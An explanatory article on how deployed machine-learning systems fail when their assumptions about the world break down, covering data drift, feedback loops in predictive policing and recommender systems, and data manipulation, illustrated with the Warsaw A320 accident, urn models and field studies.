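# Feedback loops, data drift and manipulation: how deployed AI systems lose the assumptions they were built on

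## What a deployed system assumes about the world, and three ways the assumption fails

A machine-learning system is software whose behaviour comes partly from examples rather than entirely from rules written by a programmer. Engineers collect the examples, fit a model to them, test it on examples they held back, and then deploy it, after which people start to act on its output. Shops use such models to rank products, hospitals use them to flag patients at risk, and banks use them to decide on loans. A model works only while certain conditions hold in the outside world, which can change while the code stays the same.

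The assumption can fail in three ways. The system's outputs can change the data it later receives, which creates a feedback loop. The world can change independently of the system, which engineers call drift. Or someone can deliberately alter the data to get a particular output, which is manipulation. Software engineers had a vocabulary for such failures before machine learning became common, and it is still a good way to describe exactly what goes wrong.

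### The world and the machine

The vocabulary goes back to *The World and the Machine* (1995), a conference paper by the British software engineer Michael Jackson. He argued that developers have to attend both to the machine they build and to the world in which it is supposed to be useful, and that they tend to neglect one of the two. In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) explained the distinction using a lift. The customer wants the car to come to the floor where somebody pressed the button. This requirement concerns a car, a shaft and a passenger, but the controlling computer has no direct contact with any of them. It can switch a motor on and off, set the motor's direction and read a sensor at each floor.

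The program relies on facts about the lift to stop the car level with a floor. The sensor at each floor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below that floor, and the car coasts another 8 inches after the motor stops. A program that stops the motor when the sensor comes on will therefore leave the car a quarter of an inch below the floor, which is fine. If the lift wears and the car coasts 12 inches, the same program will leave passengers with a step of almost four inches.

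Christian Kästner, a software engineering researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, uses Jackson's distinction in *Gathering Requirements*, a textbook chapter on products that contain machine learning. The chapter separates three kinds of statement:

- A **requirement (REQ)** states what should be true in the world when the system works: the car stops level with the floor.
- A **specification (SPEC)** states what the software should output for given input data, with no reference to the world outside: on the sensor signal, send the stop command.
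- An **environmental assumption (ASM)** is a statement about the world that must hold for a system meeting its specification to meet its requirement: the car coasts 8 inches.

The condition for a sound design is then

ASM ∧ SPEC ⊨ REQ

The sign ∧ means "and", and ⊨ means "entails", so the condition is that the requirement holds in every situation where the assumptions and the specification both hold. Jackson writes the same condition as E, S ⊢ R and insists that an engineer be able to deduce the requirement from the assumptions and the specification with no further knowledge of the environment. Any other fact the deduction needs is a missing assumption and belongs on the list.

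The formula guarantees nothing once an assumption is false. The requirement may still hold by luck, but checking the code won't show whether it does. A bug, in this scheme, is a mismatch between the code and the specification, and programmers have plenty of tools for finding those. In discussions of safety, security, fairness and feedback loops, Kästner considers incorrect assumptions a far more pressing problem than bugs.

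### Lufthansa Flight 2904

The standard example is an aircraft accident that involved no machine learning. On 14 September 1993 an Airbus A320 from Frankfurt landed in Warsaw in heavy rain with the wind behind it, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died.

After touchdown, an A320 slows down using its wheel brakes, spoilers (panels on the wings that destroy lift) and thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust forwards. Reverse thrust in flight would be extremely dangerous, so the software keeps the reversers locked until the aircraft is on the ground. No sensor measures this directly, so the software inferred it from other readings. According to the official inquiry, Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), the reversers unlocked when the shock absorbers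 of both main landing gears were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each. The spoilers unlocked on the same signal, or when the wheels on both sides turned faster than the equivalent of 72 knots. The crew could not override either lock.

The right landing gear touched down 770 metres past the start of the runway. About four seconds later the crew had the reverser levers fully on, but the reversers did not respond. The left gear registered contact only at 1,525 metres, nine seconds after the right, and the locks then opened as designed. The aircraft could not stop in the remaining 1,275 metres and crossed the end of the runway at 72 knots.

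Leyman's (1996) force estimates in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence* explain the delay. When the nose wheel came down, at an airspeed of 149 knots, the wings were still carrying 49.5 of the aircraft's roughly 59 tonnes. That left 9.3 tonnes on the wheels, but the rule required 6.3 tonnes on each of two shock absorbers, or 12.6 in total, so no distribution of the weight could have satisfied it at that speed. Even in a landing with level wings, Leyman estimated, the delay would have been about four seconds. The spoilers' alternative test was not met either, because the tyres were sliding on a film of water and did not spin up.

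In the terms above, the requirement was that the reversers be available when and only when the aircraft is on the ground. The specification was to unlock them when both shock absorbers signalled compression. The assumption connecting them was that an aircraft is on the ground exactly when both shock absorbers are compressed. That assumption was false for nine seconds, during which the software still met its specification.

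Kästner states the requirement only as a ban on reverse thrust in the air. The Warsaw landing complied with that ban as worded, so an engineer who checked the flight against it alone would have found nothing wrong. The landing failed the other half of the requirement, that the reversers should work once the aircraft is down. *A reference model for requirements engineering*, a set of university lecture slides by Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), includes that half by writing "if and only if".

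Teachers like this case, but they often simplify it. Kästner's chapter applies the either/or test to the reversers, although in the official report it governed only the spoilers, and the lecture slides mention only the turning of the wheels. The bigger simplification concerns blame. The Main Commission named the crew's decisions as the cause, because they continued a landing with too much speed and a tailwind well over the 10-knot limit when they could still have gone around. It found that the braking logic also affected their actions. Leyman calculated that with a different unlocking rule alone, the aircraft would have stopped after 2,745 metres, just within the 2,830 he counted as available. If the crew had kept to the airline's limits for speed and tailwind, it would have stopped after 2,225. The false assumption was therefore one of several conditions for the accident, and probably not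 the largest.

### What machine learning adds

Someone at Airbus wrote down the figure of 6,300 kg, so an investigator could later read it and work out the assumptions behind it. An investigator can't do this with a learned model, because nobody wrote down a comparable figure.

Kästner's main example is a smartwatch that detects when an elderly wearer has fallen and calls for help. Nobody knows how to define a fall in terms of accelerometer readings, so the developers use machine learning. The model's specification is to report a fall when the readings are similar to those marked as falls in the training data, a rule that the examples imply but nobody states. Godfrey and colleagues draw the same conclusion about their version of the formula. The requirement and the assumptions were always informal because they describe the real world, but with learned systems the specification becomes informal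 as well.

A specification of this kind adds the assumption that the data the system receives in use will resemble the data it learned from. Every trained model depends on this, which may be why people so rarely write it down for any particular one. In the watch example, the developers recorded falls in one network of senior homes, so the system relied on customers falling on the same kinds of floors. Customers who live in their own homes may have plush carpets, and a fall on a plush carpet produces a different pattern of acceleration.

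### Two kinds of change in the data

"Resemble" needs a more exact meaning. Write X for the inputs that a model sees and Y for the outcome it has to predict. The data then follow a joint probability distribution P(X, Y), which says how often each combination of input and outcome occurs. It splits into two factors:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X)

P(X) describes how often each input occurs, and P(Y|X) describes how likely each outcome is given the input. Either factor can change while the other stays the same.

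A hypothetical shop uses a model to predict whether a buyer will keep or return an item. The model is wrong for 5% of kitchenware orders and 20% of clothing orders. While kitchenware makes up 80% of orders and clothing 20%, the overall error rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%. The shop then expands its clothing range until the proportions are reversed, and the error rate rises to 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 20% = 17%. Only P(X) has changed, because customers treat any given item as they did before. What the model learned is still as true as it was, but more of the orders are now of the kind it predicts poorly. Statisticians call this covariate shift, and training on more clothing orders may well help.

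Now suppose the mix of orders stays the same but a manufacturer changes the cut of a popular jacket. The listing has the same size, price and photograph, so X has not changed. Buyers used to keep the jacket 90% of the time and now keep it 60%, so the prediction "will keep it" was wrong for one order in ten and is now wrong for four in ten. P(Y|X) has changed, which is often called concept drift. What the model learned about this jacket is now false, and training on older examples would make its predictions for the jacket worse. Counting incoming orders would not reveal the change, which becomes visible only when buyers return the jackets.

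### The three failures in one online shop

These two kinds of change describe what happened to the data but not why, and the remedy often depends on the reason. Kästner illustrates the reasons with a second example, an online shop that recommends products. Its software is required to rank highly the products that many customers like. It has no access to what customers like, so it uses reviews and purchase records instead. This relies on the assumptions that the reviews are honest and still current, and that the ranking did not cause the purchases the software learns from.

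To keep these apart, let θ stand for the numbers that fix the deployed model's behaviour, and let D stand for the distribution P(X, Y) from which its data come. Ordinary training picks the θ with the lowest average error on a sample from D, on the assumption that D will be the same when the model is in use.

First, the reviews may be out of date. Two-year-old praise for a phone is a poor guide to what buyers want today. The data distribution depends on time, so we write it as D_t. The ranking does not cause this change, since D_t would have changed in the same way if the shop had listed its products alphabetically. Kästner proposes changing the specification to account for the age of a review.

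The assumption about purchases fails because customers tend to buy what they see at the top of the list, and the shop then treats those purchases as evidence of what customers like. Suppose two equally good kettles have 10 and 9 sales. The shop puts the leader on top, and 70% of the next 1,000 buyers take whichever kettle is on top. The totals become 710 and 309, and a difference that began as chance now looks like a strong preference. Because the data depend on the model, we write them as D(θ). The model's real performance is its average error on D(θ), and any change to θ changes both the predictions and the data used to evaluate them.

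A feedback loop can also reduce the data that developers receive. In the smartwatch example, false alarms during gardening lead wearers to take the watch off in the garden. The developers then receive fewer recordings of gardening, the model becomes less accurate during gardening, and more people take the watch off.

Jackson allowed for this in 1997. He wrote that installing a system nearly always changes its environment, so the assumptions have to describe the environment as it will be with the system running. He noted that changes in traffic patterns and human habits are notoriously hard to predict. A developer who records what customers do before the launch has, strictly speaking, described the wrong environment, because customers may behave differently after it.

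That leaves honesty. A seller who wants a higher place can post fake reviews, or organise a flood of bad ones against a competitor. The data now come partly from an opponent who responds to θ. In the usual formal picture, the opponent starts from a true input x and replaces it with the input z that maximises

u(f_θ(z)) − c(x, z)

where f_θ(z) is the model's output for z, u is what that output is worth to the opponent, and c is the cost of turning x into z. If the top place is worth $1,000 to a seller, a batch of fake reviews pays whenever it costs less than that. Kästner suggests accepting reviews only from people who bought the product, and in these terms the rule works by raising c. It does not make anyone honest. It makes dishonesty dearer, and a sufficiently valuable top place will still attract it.

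Manipulated data are formally a case of D(θ) too, because the opponent's choice depends on θ. But unlike the kettle buyers, who wanted a kettle and didn't care about the ranking, the seller wants one particular output and will look for another way to get it if the shop blocks this one.

Manipulation takes two forms. In evasion, someone manipulates the input to a trained model, for example by shaking a sleeping person's watch on the nightstand to set off the fall alarm. In poisoning, someone manipulates the data used to train or update a model, for example by posting fake reviews that go into the next version of the ranking.

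When accuracy falls, operators usually retrain the model, which means fitting it again on data collected since the last version was deployed. Retraining often works against drift, provided that the new data arrive faster than the world changes. In a feedback loop, the old model has already influenced the new data, and there is a body of theory on whether repeated retraining then converges or diverges. With poisoning, retraining is how the fake reviews get into the model.

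## Predictive policing: patrols that generate the data used to send patrols

Predictive policing uses statistical models to forecast where crime will happen, or who will commit it, so that police can act beforehand. Place-based software processes a department's past records and marks areas on a map for officers to patrol. The requirement is that patrols go where the crime is. Because the software has only records of crime, the design rests on the environmental assumption that recorded incidents measure crime, or at least that police record the same proportion of it everywhere.

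*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) divides the records into reported incidents, which residents bring to the police, for example by phoning the emergency number, and discovered incidents, which officers come across on patrol. A burglary victim can phone from any street in the city, but an officer will only come across a drug sale on a street she is patrolling. Discovered incidents therefore depend on where the software sent her.

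### PredPol and the aftershock model

The best-known system is PredPol, later renamed Geolitica, which professors at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) developed and released in 2011. They borrowed its model from seismology. An earthquake makes further shocks nearby more likely for a while, and a burglary seems to do the same for further burglaries. The model gives the rate of incidents in area r at time t as

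λ_r(t) = μ_r + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − t_i))

where the sum runs over the past incidents in that area, which happened at times t_i. The constant μ_r is the area's background rate. Each incident raises the rate by θω at first, and the increase then fades at a speed set by ω. Added up over time, one incident contributes θ expected incidents, so with θ = 0.3 a hundred recorded burglaries lead the model to expect thirty direct "aftershocks" on top of the background. The software ranks boxes of 500 by 500 feet by this rate, and officers receive the highest-ranked ones for their shift.

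The t_i are the times of *recorded* incidents. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) explains, with a remark from Haskins, that seismologists have seismographs everywhere and will find an earthquake wherever it occurs. They can therefore ignore the difference between an event and a record of it. Police are not everywhere, so a street without patrols adds no discovered incidents to the sum, even if crimes occur there.

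This is an example of selective observation, in which people record outcomes only for the places, people or items that the system chose. Similarly, an employer that uses software to screen applicants learns about job performance only from the people it hired.

### The Oakland simulation of 2016

Kristian Lum and William Isaac of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) drew wide attention to the problem with a short article, *To predict and serve?* (2016). They ran PredPol's published algorithm on police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. They chose drug crime because health surveys provide an estimate of drug use that doesn't depend on police records. They combined one such survey with a synthetic population built from census data to estimate how many drug users live in each part of the city.

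Lum and Isaac first ran the simulation without a feedback loop. According to a summary by the American Mathematical Society (AMS), the algorithm would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of White residents, and people who were neither Black nor White at 1.5 times the White rate. Estimated drug use was similar across these groups, though slightly higher among White people, at just over 15%. Lum and Isaac next changed the simulation so that police recorded extra crime wherever the algorithm sent them. The algorithm then predicted more and more crime in the same places.

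Lum answered several objections in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*. Critics said that PredPol uses crime reports rather than arrests, and she replied that the Oakland data were also crime reports and included incidents without an arrest. Critics also said that people do not always take drugs where they live. Lum replied that about 65% of the incidents were for possession rather than dealing, and that most drug use happens indoors, often at home. This reply is only partly convincing, but only the first result depends on it. The feedback loop occurs because more patrols produce more records, regardless of where drug users live.

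PredPol's makers also pointed out that they do not forecast drug crime. Lum did not dispute this, and said the argument applied to any model fitted to such records. The Oakland study is limited because Lum and Isaac added the extra records in targeted areas themselves. The simulation therefore shows what would follow if patrols had that effect, but it cannot show that they did in Oakland, where nobody was using the software to find drug crime.

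### The loop as an urn

To study why the loop arises and how far it goes, Ensign and colleagues modeled one officer and two areas, A and B. An urn holds one ball for every recorded incident, marked with the area where the incident happened. Each morning the department draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the area marked on it and puts the ball back. If she discovers a crime there, the department adds another ball with the same mark. A's share of the balls is therefore both the department's estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that the officer is sent to A.

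The model assumes, in the software's favor, that the officer discovers crime at exactly the true rate wherever she goes, so neither prejudice nor uneven vigilance can distort the records. The goal is for each area's share of patrols to match its share of crime.

Take first the case in which both areas have the same crime rate and the urn starts with one ball for each. Days on which the officer finds nothing leave the urn unchanged, so only the additions matter. The chance that the first three additions are A, A, B in that order is

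1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12

The order A, B, A has a probability of 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, which is also 1/12, and so does B, A, A. Two As out of three therefore have a probability of 3/12, or 1/4. Three As also have a probability of 1/4 (1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4), and by symmetry so do one A and no As. In general, after n additions, every number of As from 0 to n is equally likely. In the long run, A's share of the patrols settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. One city in five would therefore end up sending over 90% of its patrols to one of two identical areas.

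If the urn starts with a balls for A and b for B, the long-run share is a draw from the distribution Beta(a, b), whose density at x is proportional to

x^(a−1) (1 − x)^(b−1)

This distribution has an average of a/(a + b) and is narrower when there are more balls at the start. With 60 and 40, A's final share falls between about 50% and 70% in roughly 19 cases out of 20. The crime rate affects only how long the process takes. The records the department held on the first day therefore decide the outcome, because nothing corrects a wrong share. If A gets 60% of the patrols, it produces on average 60% of the new records.

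The result is more extreme when the rates differ. Suppose an officer in A discovers a crime on 10% of visits and an officer in B on 11%. If A's current share is x, the next ball added is an A ball with probability

xλ_A / (xλ_A + (1 − x)λ_B)

From an even start, the probability that the next ball is an A ball is 0.10/0.21, or 47.6%, which is also A's true share of crime. But as A's share of the urn falls to that figure, the officer visits A less often, and the probability drops to 45.2%. The odds of a new A ball are always 10/11 of the odds already in the urn, so A's share keeps falling and can settle only at zero. Ensign and colleagues prove that all patrols end up in B with probability 1, even though almost half of the crime is in A.

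The proof describes the long-run outcome, which can take a very long time to reach. On the average path, B's records grow as the 1.1th power of A's. Starting from ten records each, A's share would not fall to 10% until A alone had about 35 billion records, more than any police department will collect. The loop acts much faster when the rates are further apart, or when the software discards old records, because a growing archive then doesn't dilute the new ones. PredPol trains on a limited window of data, and Ensign and colleagues imitated this in their experiments by giving each ball a 1% chance of vanishing per round.

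### Adding residents' reports

Most departments also record what residents report, and those reports arrive wherever the officer happens to be. Let w be the weight that the software gives to discoveries and 1 − w the weight it gives to reports, and assume that both follow the true crime rate. On an average day, area A then gains λ_A(wx + 1 − w) and area B gains λ_B(w(1 − x) + 1 − w). The urn is in balance when A's part of the gain equals A's share of the balls:

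x = λ_A(wx + 1 − w) / [λ_A(wx + 1 − w) + λ_B(w(1 − x) + 1 − w)]

For rates of 10% and 11% and equal weights, this simplifies to x² − 22x + 10 = 0. The solution between 0 and 1 is 11 − √111, or 0.464. With w = 0.9 the equation becomes 9x² − 30x + 10 = 0, and x is 0.376.

| Weight of discoveries | Weight of reports | A's long-run share of patrols |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 47.6% (true share) |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 46.4% |
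| 0.9 | 0.1 | 37.6% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 9.0% |
| 1 | 0 | 0% |

Ensign and colleagues correctly conclude that reports weaken the loop without removing it. When reports and discoveries have equal weight, the error is 1.2 percentage points, too small to notice in practice. It becomes serious only when discoveries dominate. The danger therefore depends heavily on the offence, because victims report many burglaries but the police learn of drug possession mostly by finding it. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026), a workshop study of British police technology, makes the same distinction and warns especially about offences that officers discover through stop and search.

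### Discarding records to undo the loop

Ensign and colleagues also propose a remedy. If the officer goes to A on 90% of days, the department should throw away 90% of the incidents she discovers there. In B, where she goes on 10% of days, it should throw away 10%. With a patrol probability of p for A, the incidents that remain arrive at these rates:

- in A: p × λ_A × (1 − p)
- in B: (1 − p) × λ_B × p

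The factor p(1 − p) is the same in both lines, so the remaining records are in the ratio λ_A to λ_B no matter how unevenly the department patrols. Reports from residents do not need to be thinned because they do not depend on the patrol.

Survey statisticians have long used a similar method. In 1952 Horvitz and Thompson showed how to estimate a total from a sample in which some units were more likely to be selected than others, by dividing each unit's value by its probability of selection. Machine learning engineers usually call this inverse-propensity weighting, and also apply it to clicks in recommender systems. Suppose two areas each have a discovery rate of 10%, and the officer spends 900 days in A and 100 in B. She will record about 90 incidents in A and 10 in B. Dividing by the patrol probabilities gives 90/0.9 = 100 and 10/0.1 = 100, which correctly shows the areas as equal. Discarding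 would leave 9 in each, which is also correct but based on far fewer records.

Both methods require every area to have a real chance of a patrol. If the officer visits an area on one day in a thousand, each incident there counts a thousand times, which makes the estimate very noisy. No weight can help with an area she never visits. Ensign and colleagues assigned patrols by lottery in their simulations, but PredPol normally sends officers to the highest-ranked boxes. If officers followed that rule strictly, every other box would have no chance of a patrol.

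The tests used Lum and Isaac's Oakland data to compare the area with the most recorded drug incidents with the runner-up and with an area picked at random. The three areas had 609, 379 and 7 recorded incidents, but their estimated rates of actual drug use were much closer, at 3.69, 2.82 and 2.36 incidents a day. If patrols are allocated in proportion to those rates, the top area should get 56.7% of them when paired with the runner-up and 61.0% when paired with the random area.

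In 1,000 simulated runs of 1,000 days, an urn fed only with discoveries moved towards sending every patrol to the top area. Including reports at equal weight made the results better but still wrong, with the two shares at about 60% and 66% by the formula above. With the correction, the urns settled around the right values in both pairings, even where the starting counts were 609 and 7.

They then ran PredPol itself 300 times, each for a simulated year, and filtered the data going in. Its predictions varied wildly from run to run without the filter, while the filtered predictions were still noisy but fluctuated around the correct shares. Because the filter changes only the input data, a city could apply it without access to the vendor's code.

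### When the reports are uneven too

The correction's weak point is its assumption that discoveries and reports both follow the true crime rate. It removes the effect of patrolling some areas more than others, but not the effect of residents in some areas phoning the police less often. If two districts each have 100 robberies, and residents report 60 in one and 30 in the other, the first will appear twice as dangerous before any patrol has set out.

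Akpinar and colleagues tested this with simulated data for Bogotá. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes their method. They generated synthetic crimes, kept a share of them based on each district's victimisation rate, and then kept a share of those based on how often victims there go to the police. They fitted two different forecasting models to the result, and both predicted too few hot spots in districts with little reporting, regardless of how much crime there was. The study did not simulate patrols, so it contained no feedback loop. It shows that switching from crimes that police discover to crimes that victims report, the obvious way to break the loop, can leave a permanent error in place. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solutions might stop working without this assumption.

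### The Los Angeles field trial

The main field evidence in PredPol's favour comes from a study that The Markup, an American news organisation, describes as the work of PredPol's founders. The study, *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018), analysed arrests from a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013.

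Every day the officers received a map with twenty boxes, each 500 by 500 feet. A random draw decided whether the map came from the algorithm or a police analyst, and the officers did not know which. The algorithm used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

Across whole divisions, the racial make-up of the people arrested was almost the same on the algorithm's days as on the analyst's (p = 0.70). In Southwest, for example, officers arrested 1,818 Black people on the algorithm's days and 1,887 on the analyst's. Inside the boxes, arrests roughly doubled on the algorithm's days, from 33 to 61 in Foothill, 34 to 57 in North Hollywood and 102 to 208 in Southwest. The algorithm's boxes also had far more reported crime. No division had a statistically significant increase in arrests per reported crime, and in Foothill the rate fell from 14.9% to 8.5%.

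The racial shares inside the boxes did not differ significantly either (p = 0.40), but the numbers there are small. The Black share of arrests went from 2 in 33 to 9 in 61 in Foothill and from 70% to 76% in Southwest, and stayed at about 26% in North Hollywood. These differences could easily be due to chance, or to a modest real effect that the trial was too small to detect.

The trial compared the pattern of arrests under the algorithm's maps with the pattern under an analyst's maps. As Brantingham and colleagues say, it does not address whether arrests under either were biased to begin with. It also could not test for a feedback loop, which works through accumulated records, because the algorithm and the analyst were compared within the same division, with the same history. If patrols on one day distorted the records, the distortion would carry over to later days whichever maps were used,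 so comparing the two kinds of day would cancel much of it out. The trial in each division lasted 239 days at most, and Semsar and colleagues note that nobody measured whether patrols grew more concentrated over time. The algorithm also received no arrest data, which removed the most direct route for a loop.

That last feature may be the most useful finding for a police department. Brantingham and colleagues think the result could hold in other cities that use the same types of data, but that pessimism may be warranted if a system uses arrests or offences that police pursue at their discretion. The urn model supports the same conclusion.

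### Baltimore: the same loop without the new software

The realistic alternative to PredPol is hot-spot policing, in which analysts map recent crimes and send officers where those crimes are most concentrated. Critics often compare PredPol instead with perfect knowledge of crime, which no department has. Semsar and colleagues simulated PredPol and hot-spot policing for Baltimore, which began using predictive tools around 2018.

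The researchers used the city's published crime records to simulate 300 days from 1 January 2019. Each day an algorithm distributed the officers, who then detected some of that day's recorded crimes. With k officers in a neighbourhood, the chance of detecting a crime there was 1 − 0.5^k, which is 50% for one officer and 87.5% for three. The detected crimes were added to the data for the next day. The researchers compared PredPol with two versions of a standard density map, one based on the past month and the other on data going back to a year before the simulation began. They ran 20 simulations of each of eight scenarios, which combined 40 or 400 officers, data with or without residents' reports (which covered 40% of crimes), and either all crime or only aggravated assault.

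PredPol performed better on average than its reputation suggests. Police detected the largest share of crimes under PredPol in seven of the eight scenarios, and in five it had the smallest gap between the average police shares of Black and White neighbourhoods. But it got worse over time. The inequality of police numbers between neighbourhoods grew in all eight scenarios under PredPol, in six under the one-month map and in three under the long-term map. On the last day, police detected the most crime under the long-term map in six of the eight scenarios. Ordinary hot-spot policing therefore also has a feedback loop, and using crime data from a longer period appears to slow it.

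The direction of the bias depended on the data. With aggravated assault records, the neighbourhoods that most often received more police than their share of crime were Black, apart from Downtown. With records of all crimes, the bias shifted towards over-policing White neighbourhoods in most scenarios, and PredPol over-policed mainly White areas such as Mount Vernon and Canton. Black neighbourhoods still received more officers on average in most of the simulations. As in the urn model, a feedback loop amplifies any lead a neighbourhood already has in the records, so which group it harms depends on the city and the offence.

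The simulation treats the police database as the full list of real crimes, so it measures bias by comparison with records that may already be biased. It also uses one reporting rate for all neighbourhoods and assumes that patrols deter no crime, although deterrence is the reason for sending them. Because the underlying crimes are real, their pattern shifts with the seasons. Semsar and colleagues stopped at 300 days partly because, over a longer period, they could not have distinguished the effects of the feedback loop from this drift.

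### What deployments show

In 2021 The Markup published the first independent analysis of PredPol's actual predictions, using files that Gizmodo had found unprotected on the web. The analysis covered 5.9 million predictions for 38 American cities and counties. The software concentrated its predictions on the areas with the most Black, Latino and poor residents. In 20 of the 38 jurisdictions, most White residents lived in areas that the software targeted less than the median or not at all, while the same was true of most Black residents in only four.

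A feedback loop would produce this pattern, but so would uneven reporting or a real difference in crime, and the predictions alone are not enough to distinguish among them. Finding a loop requires knowing whether the predictions changed what the police did. The Markup sent more than 100 records requests, but most agencies refused. In the 11 departments that supplied arrest data, arrest rates in the predicted areas were the same on days with and without a prediction. This is weak evidence against a strong day-to-day loop through arrests, but it may also mean that officers ignored the software. Only one department provided more than a few days of data on whether officers had responded to the predictions, and those records were too sparse to trust.

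*Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn't be trusted*, a 2026 investigation by Wilding and Burgess for Liberty Investigates and WIRED, examined Britain's Avon and Somerset Police, which built at least 23 models. Most score people rather than places, for example on their risk of committing a burglary or going missing. The auditing firm Eticas reviewed performance data for 13 of the models and found that most had low precision, meaning that a high proportion of the people they flagged were flagged wrongly. For more than three years, fewer than one in ten of the people one burglary model marked as high risk went on to offend. The force replied that it had never deployed that model, and that an automated process had kept scoring it on an old file.

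Two other models, for children at risk of sexual or criminal exploitation, did go into use. Council staff in Bristol lost confidence in them, and the council had stopped using them by June 2023. An independent review traced the decline to a change in inputs after the police stopped using the council's data on matters such as school absence and relied only on their own files.

None of this is evidence of a feedback loop, because a model can have low precision when the event is rare or someone removed its best inputs, even if its output never affected its data. A loop is easier to miss when it makes a bad model look good. Suppose a police force flags 100 people out of 200 at random, and 20 people in each half commit an offence. Officers watch the flagged half closely and catch 16 of the 20 offenders, but catch only 4 of the 20 in the other half. In the records, flagged people offend four times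 as often as the others, so the random flags appear to predict offending.

Avon and Somerset Police state that they monitor each deployed model at regular intervals to check that it performs as expected. If they measure performance against offences known to the police, these checks would detect the low precision but not the feedback loop. Detecting the loop requires either a count of offences that does not depend on police attention, such as a victim survey, or a log of where officers went.

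## Recommender systems trained on choices they influenced

A recommender system picks which few products, songs or videos from a large catalogue each user sees first. Users rarely rate anything, but everything they click, play or buy is recorded, and large platforms train mainly on these records. The system is required to show people things they like. It meets this requirement only under the environmental assumption that clicks, plays and purchases reveal preferences.

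The system itself weakens this assumption. A model scores the catalogue, the scores determine what users see, and users choose from what they see. The company then adds those choices to the training data and retrains the model. A song that is never shown gets no plays, just as a street without patrols adds no discovered crimes to police records. The data therefore mix what users wanted with what an earlier model showed them, a problem that *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) calls algorithmic confounding. Platforms have an advantage over police departments because they can log every item they displayed, to whom and in which position.

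### Popularity, narrowed records and changed tastes

The loop can have three effects, which are easy to confuse because they all leave the same kind of trace in the data.

Popular items can gain exposure because they are popular, as the kettle with one extra sale did in the first section. This effect involves the whole audience rather than any one person.

A single user's record can also narrow. Suppose a listener likes jazz and folk equally but happens to play three jazz albums in her first week. The system fills her page with jazz, and she picks from the page. After a month, 90% of her recorded plays are jazz, although she would play folk just as happily if the page showed it.

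Or her taste can actually change. After a year of jazz, she may have come to prefer it, and would now skip the folk albums even if a page offered both equally.

If popularity or a narrowed record is the problem, the assumption is false and better data would correct the model. If her taste has changed, her clicks once again accurately reflect what she likes, and the model predicts them well. Someone may still object to the influence, but more data won't resolve that objection. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of research on predictions that change what they predict, describes a classification by Pagan and colleagues that makes the same distinction. In a "model" loop, earlier decisions determine which cases enter the training data, while in an "individual" loop, the decision changes the person.

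### Ninety clicks against twelve

Suppose a shop has shown item A 900 times and item B 100 times, and customers clicked A 90 times and B 12 times. A model trained on raw click counts will rank A far above B, even though customers clicked B on 12% of showings and A on only 10%.

Recommenders usually fill the page from the top of the click ranking. If the shop does this with one place to fill, A gets all of the next 1,000 showings and B stays at 12 clicks for good. If the shop divided those showings in proportion to clicks, A would get 882 and B 118, and B would slowly catch up as long as the click rates held.

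Dividing clicks by showings is therefore an improvement, but the comparison of 10% with 12% has two weaknesses of its own. One is position bias, the tendency of people to click what is near the top of a list because it is near the top. In their simulations, Chaney and colleagues multiplied an item's appeal in place n by n^(−0.8), which approximates measured click rates. By this formula an item in third place gets about 42% of the clicks it would get in first place. The same data then support quite different conclusions:

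| Where the shop showed the items | A's rate, adjusted to first place | B's rate, adjusted to first place |
|---|---|---|
| Both in first place | 10% | 12% |
| A first, B third | 10% | 29% |
| A third, B first | 24% | 12% |

The middle row is the most likely, since the item with more clicks usually ranks higher. In that case the simple rate still undervalues B, but the shop can't tell without a log of positions.

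The other weakness is B's small sample. Its 12 clicks in 100 showings are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 20%, while A's 900 showings put its rate between about 8% and 12%. If the two items were equally attractive, a gap of two points or more would still turn up over half the time. Two fewer clicks on B would have made the rates identical. The shop would need about 3,800 showings of each item to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 10% and 12% at the usual 5% significance level, but the loop keeps B from being shown that often.

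### Music Lab: eight runs of the same history

Early popularity can determine outcomes even when no model is learning. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts set up a website called Music Lab, where 14,341 people could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Most participants came from a website for teenagers.

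A real market has only one history, so nobody can tell whether a hit would become a hit again if that history were repeated. Salganik and colleagues addressed this by creating eight separate "worlds", each starting with every song's download count at zero. They randomly assigned each newcomer to one of these worlds or to an independent group. Members of the independent group saw only the names of the bands and songs, while people in a world also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. The researchers measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the independent group, where nobody could follow anyone else's choices.

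The researchers ran the experiment twice. In experiment 1, the songs appeared in a grid, shuffled for each visitor. In experiment 2, visitors in the worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded song on top, while the independent group saw a column in random order.

In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group, and more unequal in experiment 2 than in experiment 1. Which songs became hits varied between worlds. A song's market share differed more between two worlds than between random halves of the independent group, and this unpredictability was also greater with the ranked column. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

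The grid isolates the influence of other people's choices, because shuffling removed any advantage of position. The ranked column made the counts more conspicuous but also put the popular songs where people look first, so the further rise in inequality may owe as much to position bias as to social influence. The combination is realistic for a platform, since a list sorted by popularity is one of the simplest recommenders.

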